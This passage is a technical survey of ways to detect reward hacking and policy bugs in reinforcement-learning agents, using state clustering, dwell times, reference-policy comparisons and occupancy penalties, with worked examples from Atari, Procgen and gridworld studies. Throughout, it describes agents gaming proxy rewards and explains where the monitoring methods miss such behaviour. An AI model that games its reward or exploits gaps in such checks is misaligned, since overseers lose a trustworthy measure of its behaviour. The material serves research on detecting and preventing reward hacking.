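Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic summary called a *semi-aggregated Markov decision process*. It treats each cluster as one state and each move from one cluster to another as one action, or *skill*.

Ordinary k-means ignores time, so an agent near the border between two clusters can seem to jump back and forth. The researchers therefore compared each cluster centre with a window of $w$ steps on either side of the current step. If $x_t$ is the point at step $t$ and $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$, the point's cluster is

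$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

Suppose the points are 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the centres are 0 and 10. Ordinary k-means produces two three-step stays at 0 with a one-step visit to 10 between them. With $w = 1$, the window around the middle point is 0, 10, 0. Its summed squared distance is 100 to centre 0 and 200 to centre 10, so the middle point is assigned to centre 0 and all seven points form a single stay. The window removes jitter, but it would also remove a real one-step visit.

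The summary then records two quantities for each pair of clusters: the share $P_{ij}$ of departures from cluster $i$ that lead to cluster $j$, and the average number of steps $k_{ij}$ the agent spends in $i$ before such a departure. The average dwell time in cluster $i$ follows directly:

$$\bar D_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, k_{ij}$$

If nine out of ten departures happen after 10 steps and the tenth happens after 200, the average dwell time is 29 steps. The occasional long stay would be visible in the separate values of $k_{ij}$ but not in the average.

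Some of the researchers' choices make the summary less useful for finding faults. They left out any transition making up less than 10 per cent of departures from a cluster, so a trap the agent entered on one departure in 20 could be missing from the diagram. They also tried 15 to 25 clusters and several window lengths, and one of their four criteria for choosing among the results favoured clusters that the agent seldom leaves. The dwell times therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the clusters.

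The choice of features can also create a false loop. In a small maze, Zahavy and colleagues had an agent fetch a ball and bring it back along an overlapping route. Clustering by position alone merges the outward and return journeys, so in the shared corridor the agent would seem to choose at random between going towards the ball and going home. Its direction actually depends on whether it has reached the ball. Giving the return journey separate coordinates solved this.

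They also tested whether transitions between clusters could predict a bad run. They built the summary from 100 trajectories and estimated transition probabilities separately for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring runs. In 60 new runs, they "ejected" a run once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring group. The remaining runs scored 36 per cent higher than the full set in Breakout, 20 per cent higher in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent higher in Pacman.

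These gains came from leaving the ejected games out of the average, since nobody took them over. They still suggest that cluster transitions contain early signs of a low score. The same test would fail to detect reward hacking, because the runs that exploited the reward would be in the high-scoring group.

### Unstable maps and similar pixels

t-SNE can produce different maps for the same agent. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, collected nearly 25,000 states from a CoinRun agent and mapped them with t-SNE. The map changed drastically when they used only half of the states, and a different random seed also produced a very different map. The algorithm starts from a random arrangement and gradually improves it, so it can end with different layouts of the same data.

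For the Atari summaries, Zahavy and colleagues ran their clustering on the t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate. They varied the number of clusters and the window length but did not report repeating the analysis on new t-SNE maps, which might have led to different dwell times.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Atari games cannot show whether clusters reflect the meaning of a situation or only its appearance. Atari scenes are fixed, so states with the same meaning usually look alike. Zahavy and colleagues had some evidence against this, since their network gave the unfinished-tunnel states in Breakout the same high value as ordinary tunnel states. But they also found that the network's estimates depended on the digits of the score, which are unrelated to the position of the ball or bricks.

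This objection matters more for some faults than for others. If an agent freezes on one screen, grouping by appearance is enough to find the fault. A mistake that an agent repeats in many different-looking levels is harder to find, because its occurrences would fall into different clusters.

#### Clusters trained into the agent

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on varied scenes from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels. They added a small network trained to reduce the agent's features to two numbers while preserving which states are similar. A *vector quantiser* then assigns each state to the nearest of eight learned points. Because the mapping is fixed after training, dropping half of the states or changing the plotting seed doesn't change where the remaining states appear on the map. This repeatability doesn't show that another training run would produce the same eight clusters.

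The result closest to a dwell-time finding comes from the game Ninja, in which the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the right edge of the level. One cluster covered the final approach to the mushroom. In one episode, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge for a long time without leaving this cluster, even though no mushroom was on the screen. The cluster seemed to depend on the wall at the right edge, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent had mistaken the wall for the signal to make its final approach.

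Their figures also allow a rough comparison of dwell times. In 50,000 Ninja states, the trained agent changed cluster on 26.8 per cent of steps, so its average stay in a cluster was just under four steps. The long stay on the ledge would therefore stand out, although the researchers did not report its length or the usual stay in that cluster. The average stay was about nine steps in FruitBot and between four and five in Jumper.

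In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot with the help of a radar display. Some states belonged to a "touching the carrot" cluster although no carrot was visible, and the researchers suspected that the cluster depended on the radar rather than the carrot. When they erased the carrot from a frame, the frame stayed in the same cluster. This supports their suspicion, although they reported only this one edited frame.

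Fifteen people also rated clips from the clusters, with ten rating each game. Average scores ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 on a five-point scale for statements such as "the clips consistently display the same skill". The raters had no randomly grouped clips for comparison, so some of their agreement may reflect how repetitive these games are.

The evidence that the clusters reflect more than appearance is also mixed. The average pixel difference between states in the same Ninja cluster rose from 88 before training to 142 after. We would expect this if the network had learned to group different-looking scenes. However, a trained agent also travels further and sees more varied scenery, which could increase the difference by itself.

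The method has two practical limits for finding faults. The cluster label is an input to the policy, so adding the module to a finished agent requires retraining the agent. Zhang and colleagues also say that the clusters become chaotic when a policy is far from optimal, and those are often the policies an observer most needs to examine.

### Clustering paths instead of single states

A state may look normal even when the path through it is not. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, therefore grouped pieces of trajectories. They studied Mountain Car, in which a weak car must reach the top of the hill on its right, rolling up the opposite slope first if it lacks the speed to drive straight up. They set the reward at −1 per step and 100 for reaching the top, so a higher return always meant a faster run.

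They ran the trained policy from 100 combinations of position and speed and recorded the activations of the 64 units in its second-to-last layer. In PCA, 13 dimensions captured over 99.9 per cent of the variation, so they reduced the data to that number with PaCMAP, which is designed to preserve both the overall layout of the data and close neighbours.

Remman and Lekkas clustered the resulting paths with TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory where its direction changes sharply. It then groups segments that lie close together and point in similar directions, even if they come from different runs. TRACLUS treats segments with too few neighbours as noise. Many segments were labelled this way, so Remman and Lekkas added a step that assigned each one to the closest cluster.

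Two regions looked suspicious, both near the border between the car having enough energy to climb directly and having too little. In one, the car accelerated towards the goal but then rolled back. Remman and Lekkas restarted the run and forced the car to accelerate left on its first step, which raised the return from 17 to 22. In the other region, the car changed its direction of acceleration early in the run. Forcing it to accelerate right for its first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

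With this reward, a return of 17 corresponds to 83 penalised steps and a return of 22 to 78, so the first change saved five steps, and the second saved four. These interventions are better evidence than the clusters alone because they show that a better action was available.

However, each result comes from one start state. Remman and Lekkas did not report how often the same change helped elsewhere in the region, or how often forcing an action helped outside the suspicious regions. Few trained policies are perfect, so changing the first action might save a few steps from many start states. Remman and Lekkas also acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found these faults without clustering.

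TRACLUS found 17 clusters in the original 64 dimensions and 42 after processing with PaCMAP. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 because several of the 17 seemed to mix different behaviours. One of the 42 also seemed mixed, but they attributed this to a fault in the policy. A mixed cluster can mean that the algorithm grouped unlike situations or that the agent acts inconsistently in similar ones, and distinguishing the two requires a test such as the forced actions.

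#### Grouping runs that start badly

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, clustered only runs in which they had already found evidence of a fault. They recorded an agent during safety tests and used the recordings to train a second agent, the *challenger*. They searched for start states from which the challenger earned more reward than the original agent. Each of these states shows that the original agent could have done better, even if nobody knows the best possible score.

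The search used visit records as one of its guides. The researchers divided the state space into regions and measured how many of the regions visited by the original agent the challenger also visited:

$$I = \frac{|H_{\text{agent}} \cap H_{\text{challenger}}|}{|H_{\text{agent}}|}$$

Here $H$ is the set of regions an agent visits from a given start. The search favoured starts from which the two agents visited few of the same regions. Without this preference, it found between 18 and 54 per cent fewer faults, depending on the task, so differences in where the two agents went helped to locate poor performance.

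He and colleagues grouped the original agent's runs from the faulty starts by how similar they were. They measured the distance between each pair of runs with dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one sequence to line it up with another and adds up the remaining differences. They then used *hierarchical clustering*, which repeatedly merged the two closest groups until the next merge would exceed a chosen distance. They set this limit as a fraction of the largest merging distance and counted each remaining group as a behavioural pattern.

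| Task | Faulty starts found | Patterns, limit 0.1 | Patterns, limit 0.2 | Patterns, limit 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

The figures are averages over five searches. The number of patterns is stable only in MountainCar. In CartPole, it falls from 100 to 4 as the limit rises, and at the lowest limit nearly every run is its own pattern. Walker2D is similar at that limit, so clustering would hardly reduce the number of runs a person has to watch. He and colleagues counted the patterns but did not describe what the agent did in them.

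Dynamic time warping is also poorly suited to finding agents that linger. If one run visits states A, B and C for a step each, and another visits the same states but stays in B for 100 steps, the method can stretch the first run to match the second exactly, giving a distance of zero even though only the second agent stalled. Anyone using this distance should compare run lengths and dwell times separately.

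The method also judges runs by the training reward, so it can find policy bugs but not flaws in the reward itself. In CoastRunners, for example, a challenger that circled the lagoon more efficiently would show only that the original agent could have collected reward faster.

### Learned codes for stretches of behaviour

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only recorded states and actions, without access to the agent's network. It uses a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses its input into one of a limited list of codes. This VQ-VAE takes sequences of up to 60 steps as input and learns codes from which it can predict the states that follow.

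Small variations can give the same behaviour different codes, so the researchers grouped the codes with *spectral clustering*. This method treats the codes as points joined by links and divides them where the links are weak. The strength of the link from code $c_i$ to code $c_j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert^2$$

The first term is how often one code follows the other, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Rishav and colleagues say the second term groups similar codes together, but as printed it links codes more strongly the further apart they are. Anyone repeating the method should therefore check the formula against their implementation.

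They first tested the method on three tasks: Seaquest, a simulated running robot, and a small grid with lava and two goals. The recordings came from partly trained agents, so they contained plenty of poor behaviour. They then looked at each cluster and named it, with names such as "stuck at obstacle/wall" and "running into obstacle/wall" in the grid, and "firing randomly from same location" in Seaquest.

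An observer looking for policy bugs would hope to find clusters like these, but Rishav and colleagues note that the meaning of the "stuck" cluster was hard to confirm by eye. They also chose $\lambda$ separately for each task to get clusters that people could interpret, so the tidy list of behaviours is partly a product of the tuning.

To connect an action to a cluster, the researchers then train a separate imitation model on the examples in each cluster and find the model whose prediction best matches the agent's action. For example, an action in Seaquest might match the model trained on the "filling oxygen" cluster. The published version of the study covers four tasks, and Rishav and colleagues report that their method beat explanations based on whole trajectories in fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence.

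Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the training experiences that led an agent to learn a behaviour. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as attributing an agent's decisions to clusters of training trajectories. The explanation for an action can therefore change if a new clustering moves the relevant trajectories into a different group.

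Like the Atari, Procgen and Mountain Car studies, Rishav and colleagues group behaviour by similarity. None of the four studies gives the clustering algorithm a measure of how long the agent stays in a region or how soon it returns. An observer could add these measures by describing each stay by its region, its duration, the time since the last visit and the reward earned. Short, rewarded laps would then form a different group from long, unrewarded stalls, even if both happened in the same place.

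### When the data contain no clear clusters

Some recordings may not divide into groups at all. In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn an internal model of their environment to predict what will happen next. They compressed the model's 2,048-number description of each state with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together. They then applied HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and marks the rest as noise.

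In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the clusters corresponded to stages of the task. One 24-step episode split into three clusters, with boundaries where the agent picked up a key and where it opened a door. In StarCraft II, a much more complex strategy game, HDBSCAN marked every point in every episode as noise. Mathes and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the MiniGrid agents had trained for longer and had a simpler environment to learn, but they did not test either explanation.

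The StarCraft II result also shows that the choice of algorithm matters. K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies, so it would have divided the same data into neat groups. The extra step that Remman and Lekkas added to TRACLUS likewise put every segment in a cluster. Dwell times computed from such clusters will look equally precise whether or not the clusters are real.

Mathes and colleagues had more success when they clustered short text descriptions of events in StarCraft II. The descriptions included step numbers, so a marine approaching a particular shard at steps 13 to 14 fell into a different cluster from the same marine approaching it at steps 45 to 48. Separating events by time helps to summarise an episode in order, but it could hide a loop, just as a visible clock prevents two frames from matching.

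An observer can test for unstable clusters by repeating the whole analysis with new random seeds and with half of the rollouts removed. The cluster numbers and the shape of the map may change harmlessly, but the same steps should still be grouped together. If a 200-step stay in one analysis becomes 60 short visits in another, the observer should check the recording to see whether the agent's position, actions and surroundings really repeat.

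## Deciding what counts as unusual

In the boat race, the shuffling boat spends 48 of its 96 steps on one arrow cell. Whether that is unusually long depends on the comparison. It matches the boat's own average, because the boat spends the other 48 steps in the only other cell it visits. But it is four times the 12 steps that a boat doing proper laps spends in each cell. A person steering the boat would probably do laps too. An earlier copy of the agent might have wandered around the whole ring, or might already have been shuffling.

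Observers can compare an agent's behaviour with its own average, a trusted reference policy, human runs, or earlier *checkpoints* (copies of the policy saved during training). Each comparison can reveal some faults and hide others.

### The agent's own average

Comparing an agent's behaviour with its own average requires only its rollouts. This comparison can reveal a stall in an agent that normally keeps moving, but it can miss a fault that takes up most of the agent's time, because that fault also determines the average.

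Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use state visit counts to find *interestingness elements*, which are moments that may help a person understand an agent. A state $s$ is a frequent situation if its visit count $n(s)$ is above a threshold or among the $k$ highest, and an infrequent situation if $n(s)$ is below a threshold or among the $k$ lowest. The user chooses the thresholds and $k$.

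For rewards and learned values, they use a statistical rule for outliers. A value $x$ is an outlier if

$$|x - \bar x| > \lambda\sigma$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ is an arbitrary threshold. An observer could apply the same rule to visit counts, but a few dominant states can hide themselves by raising the standard deviation. The shuffling boat visits two cells 48 times each and the other six never, so the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is about 21. The two busy cells are only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a threshold of $\lambda = 2$ would flag nothing.

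#### Whether people can use the highlights

Sequeira and Gervasio tested their elements with three agents trained to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across logs on a river to reach a lily pad. The first agent had well-chosen settings. The second could see cars from too far away and was overcautious on the road. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200. Since a lily pad was worth only 5,000 points, the third agent avoided the river and never reached one.

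A program selected clips of about five seconds around each kind of interesting state. The researchers recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. They said where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice. The researchers scored the answers against the game records on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

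Summaries that mixed frequent and infrequent states worked well for two of the agents. The mismatch on where the agent needed practice was 0.01 for the first agent and 0.04 for the overcautious one. With infrequent states alone, the mismatch for the overcautious agent was 0.75, so people needed to see its ordinary behaviour too. The study did not include randomly chosen clips as a comparison, which would have shown how much the selection helped.

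No summary worked well for the agent with the faulty reward, which avoided the river. The mixed summary had the lowest mismatch of the eleven, at 0.44. People thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. The scoring would also have penalised the right answer, because it measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never entered the river and so never died there.

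Sequeira and Gervasio counted state visits over 2,000 training games as well as 2,000 test games. A state could therefore be classed as frequent because the agent explored it early in training. Someone checking a finished policy should count only visits from the test games.

### A policy that someone trusts

A reference policy can expose a fault that dominates the agent's behaviour if the reference does not share that fault. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, based an early benchmark, Polynomaly, on this idea. They had found that larger networks sometimes switched abruptly to reward hacking. In one traffic simulation, smaller networks let a car merge onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed, the proxy reward, but left the car's passengers stuck.

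In Polynomaly, a detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark covers two road layouts and a simulation of COVID restrictions, with 74 policies across five combinations of environment and faulty reward. One researcher labelled the policies by their true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases, and 38 of the 74 were problematic. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, which had achieved reasonable true reward without reward hacking.

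The detectors compared the unknown policy's actions with the trusted policy's, without checking whether the trusted policy would have reached the same states. They ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measured how far its action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's in the same state. They then took either the mean or the range of these distances over the rollout.

The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

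| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights in reward | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed replaces journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights in reward | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
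| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The range worked best on the COVID task, perhaps because the larger network differed mainly in imposing restrictions earlier, and averaging can hide such a brief disagreement.

The samples were also very small. The detector's 81 per cent on the first task came from ordering 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F-1 score, which combines precision and recall, at the alarm threshold that maximises it. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, the same as a detector that flagged all ten policies.

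### Why small differences in action can matter

Comparing actions can miss a fault that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated diabetes treatment. The proxy reward penalises the cost of insulin, so a policy learns to give slightly less insulin. Its action probabilities stay close to those of the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing the two policies' occupancies shows the difference clearly.

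They also prove that no penalty in a broad family that compares policies' actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses an agent that nearly always starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad state with a higher proxy reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the reference policy moves with probability 0.01 at each step while another policy moves with probability 0.02. This difference of one percentage point reduces the good state's share of discounted time from about a half to about a third. As the discount factor approaches 1, an ever smaller difference in action probabilities has the same effect.

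The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model trained on single replies, because the model's reply does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### A bound based on occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an exploit that still beats a poor reference policy would not count.

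They measure the difference between the occupancies $\mu_\pi$ of the trained policy and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Dividing by the reference's occupancy makes the divergence large when the agent spends time where the reference seldom goes. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in average reward relative to the reference, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

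$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the true reward must have risen, even though nobody can observe it. A weaker correlation or a larger divergence requires a larger gain in proxy reward. The bound does not apply if the agent uses a state-action pair that the reference policy never uses.

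#### An example with two states

Suppose a boat is either on the track or in a lagoon, and on the track it can drive fast or slowly. The proxy reward gives 1 point for each step of fast driving and each step in the lagoon, but the true reward, which reflects what the designers value, gives 1 point only for fast driving. Out of every nine steps, the reference policy drives fast for four, drives slowly for four and spends one in the lagoon. Over these steps the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

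One trained policy always drives fast and another always stays in the lagoon.

| | Reference | Always fast | Always in lagoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average proxy reward | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Average true reward | 0.44 | 1 | 0 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Lowest $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ allowed by the bound | 0 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| Actual $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ | 0 | 1.12 | −0.89 |

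Both trained policies gain 0.89 standard deviations of proxy reward. For the fast boat, the bound subtracts $0.6 \times \sqrt{1.25} = 0.67$, so the true reward must rise by at least $(0.89 - 0.67)/0.8 = 0.28$ standard deviations. For the lagoon boat, it subtracts 1.70, which allows a large loss of true reward.

A positive bound can rule out reward hacking, but a negative bound does not prove that the agent is hacking its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a policy improves on both rewards even though the bound can never rise above zero.

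#### Training with an occupancy penalty

The experiments used the divergence as a penalty during training, so they test whether it prevents reward hacking, not whether it detects hacking in a finished policy. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with chi-squared penalties on either actions or state-action occupancy. In the tomato gridworld, a robot is supposed to water plants but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

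| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference. The occupancy penalty beat the action penalty in all four environments, most clearly in glucose control, where it closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it closed only 11 per cent.

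These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the weight that way.

### Training against the worst hidden reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption about correlation but train the agent against the worst true reward that would satisfy it. For a given policy, they derive the worst case exactly. In the notation above, it is

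$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

This raises the fast boat's guaranteed gain from 0.28 to 0.31. It gives −0.89 for the lagoon boat, which is its actual loss.

Across traffic, pandemic, glucose, tomato and language-model tasks, policies trained with the new method had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier penalty, and their true rewards remained competitive. The improved worst case is expected, since the new method optimises for it. The evaluation left out trajectories containing state-action pairs that the reference never visited, and reported their share separately. The correlation gives no information about the reward for those pairs, so the worst exploits could involve them.

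The new method still needs a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues chose the value that produced the best worst-case return, which avoids using the hidden reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show which features the policy is most likely to exploit, and this helps a designer revise the proxy. The variant lost much of its advantage when the test reward depended on features it had not used in training.

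### Comparing two sets of visits in practice

In a small grid, an observer can count visits and calculate the divergence directly from the counts. Larger environments have too many states for this, so Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. both train a *discriminator*, a network that predicts whether a state-action pair came from the agent or the reference.

The discriminator's guesses give the ratio between the two occupancies. Suppose the agent spends 20 per cent of its steps on one pair and the reference spends 5 per cent. Given equal numbers of samples from each, an ideal discriminator would assign the pair an 80 per cent probability of coming from the agent. Those odds are four to one, the same as the ratio of the occupancies. For finding faults, this ratio is more useful than the total divergence, because an observer can rank states by it and watch what the agent does in the highest-ranked ones.

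A poorly trained discriminator can miss the most important states. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original occupancy penalty still visited some state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited, because the discriminator received too few updates. More training for the discriminator greatly reduced those visits. They found no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but could not rule out that the discriminator had missed rare ones.

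*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) pools states from many policies and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters. For each policy, it then shifts the cluster centres towards the states that policy visits. The list of shifted centres represents the policy, and the distance between two lists measures how differently two agents behave. The method handles continuous states and does not need the agents' action probabilities.

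Because only the centres move, two agents that visit the same places for very different lengths of time can have similar lists. An observer looking for stalls should also compare the share of time each agent spends in each cluster.

Two samples from the same policy will differ a little by chance, whichever method the observer uses. The observer can estimate this chance difference by splitting the reference's rollouts in half and comparing the halves. Any real difference should be larger than the one between the halves.

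### Human runs and earlier checkpoints

Comparing agents with human runs can reveal an exploit shared by every agent trained on the same faulty reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard mathematical model of human driving as the reference in their traffic experiments. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so a policy that blocks the road stands out. Human runs would probably also have exposed the Seaquest agent that never visited the bottom third of the screen.

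The best way to do a task may differ from the way people do it. An agent with faster reactions may safely take a route that no person would attempt, and the states it visits would look abnormal compared with human runs. People may also play for fun, explore or give up, so the observer needs runs by people who were trying to do what the designers want.

Earlier checkpoints take little effort to save and can show when a behaviour began. If an agent's time in one region jumps from 2 to 40 per cent between two checkpoints, the observer knows which region and which stretch of training to examine. However, ordinary learning also changes where an agent goes, and an exploit learned early will already be present in the earlier checkpoint.

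The proxy reward may give no clear warning that an agent has started reward hacking. Pan and colleagues compared checkpoints from the first 1 per cent of training with those that earned the highest proxy reward. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward was usually lower in the trained agents, but still high, even when they were reward hacking. They compared only rewards, so their results do not show whether a change in state visits would have given better warning.

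### When correct behaviour is unusual too

The strongest evidence against occupancy penalties also used an earlier checkpoint as the reference. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. The safe policy was trained only in a version of the world without the exploit. Further training on the proxy reward produced the hacking policy, and further training on the true reward produced the correct policy. The paper tested whether any penalty weight $\lambda$ would rank the correct policy above the other two.

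Let $J$ be a policy's proxy return and $D$ its divergence from the safe policy, with subscripts for the safe, correct and hacking policies. The correct policy beats the safe one if $\lambda < (J_C - J_S)/D_C$. If the hacking policy has the larger divergence, the correct policy beats it when

$$\lambda > \frac{J_H - J_C}{D_H - D_C}$$

Suppose the safe reference policy, the correct policy and the hacking policy have proxy returns of 10, 14 and 30, and the correct policy has a divergence of 2 from the reference. The correct policy scores higher than the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 2. If the hacking policy has a divergence of 4, the correct policy scores higher than it only if the weight is above 8, so no weight meets both conditions. If the hacking policy has a divergence of 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 works. The penalty therefore succeeds only if the exploit takes the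 agent much further from the reference than the correct behaviour does.

The table shows the share of ten random seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The researchers tried two divergences and two ways of turning learned values into a stochastic policy. The soft-Q policy favours actions according to their estimated value, and the other policy takes the best action but has a 5 per cent chance of choosing at random instead.

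| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft-Q, chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q, Kullback–Leibler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, Kullback–Leibler | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. Even in those cases, the weight could differ between seeds, so a designer might not find one that worked for every seed.

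This result does not contradict the bound, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training might have produced a fourth policy that was better than the safe one without being the best possible. Laidlaw and colleagues promise only an improvement over the safe policy, and they achieved it in their own version of the tomato gridworld.

The disagreement depends mainly on whether good improvements also move the agent away from the reference. In the two-state example, the fast boat had a small divergence because the reference already drove fast on four steps in nine. If the reference instead drove fast on one step in nine and spent four in the lagoon, the two rewards would still be positively correlated, but the divergences would swap, to 8 for the fast boat and 1.25 for the lagoon boat. Since both boats earn the same proxy reward, every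 penalty weight would favour the lagoon boat.

The same limit applies to detection. A large difference in visits is a good reason to suspect a fault if the reference already performs the task in roughly the right way, but if the reference is a cautious policy that has not yet learned the task, the difference may simply mean that the agent has learned it.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that does not require the agent to stay close to a reference policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In seven tasks, this gave results comparable to training on the true reward. However, the agent needs initial data without any hacking, and the researchers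 acknowledge that the method could miss an exploit like the one in CoastRunners. If the agent has already learned that hitting targets is valuable, its estimates will favour circling to hit them.

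## Evidence from Atari games

Researchers have reported trained agents that stall, loop or exploit the scoring in about a dozen Atari games. Most found the behaviour by watching the agent play, sometimes after using a map or chart of its movements to decide where to look. Few began by counting how often the agent visited each state.

### Seaquest: nine agents that never come up for air

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, made so that others could compare the agents' behaviour as well as their scores. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained by three of the algorithms (A2C, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm) never learned to surface for air. A2C raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than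 expected. The other two make random changes to the network's weights and favour the changes that score well.

All nine runs, three for each algorithm, ended in the same routine, with the submarine diving to the bottom and shooting fish until it ran out of oxygen. Deep Q-networks and their variants used more sophisticated strategies. Such and colleagues give no scores for the nine runs, but the routine is a policy bug because a submarine that surfaces can go on scoring.

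They saw the routine in a grid of videos, with one column per algorithm and one row per training run. Two analyses of visited states were consistent with the videos. First, they recorded the console's memory at every step and placed the records from all the runs on a single t-SNE map. The A2C and evolution-strategy agents covered much the same regions, while Ape-X, a variant of the deep Q-network, covered a different one. Second, they trained a classifier to predict which algorithm had produced a given frame. In Seaquest, it often confused the three algorithms that shared the routine.

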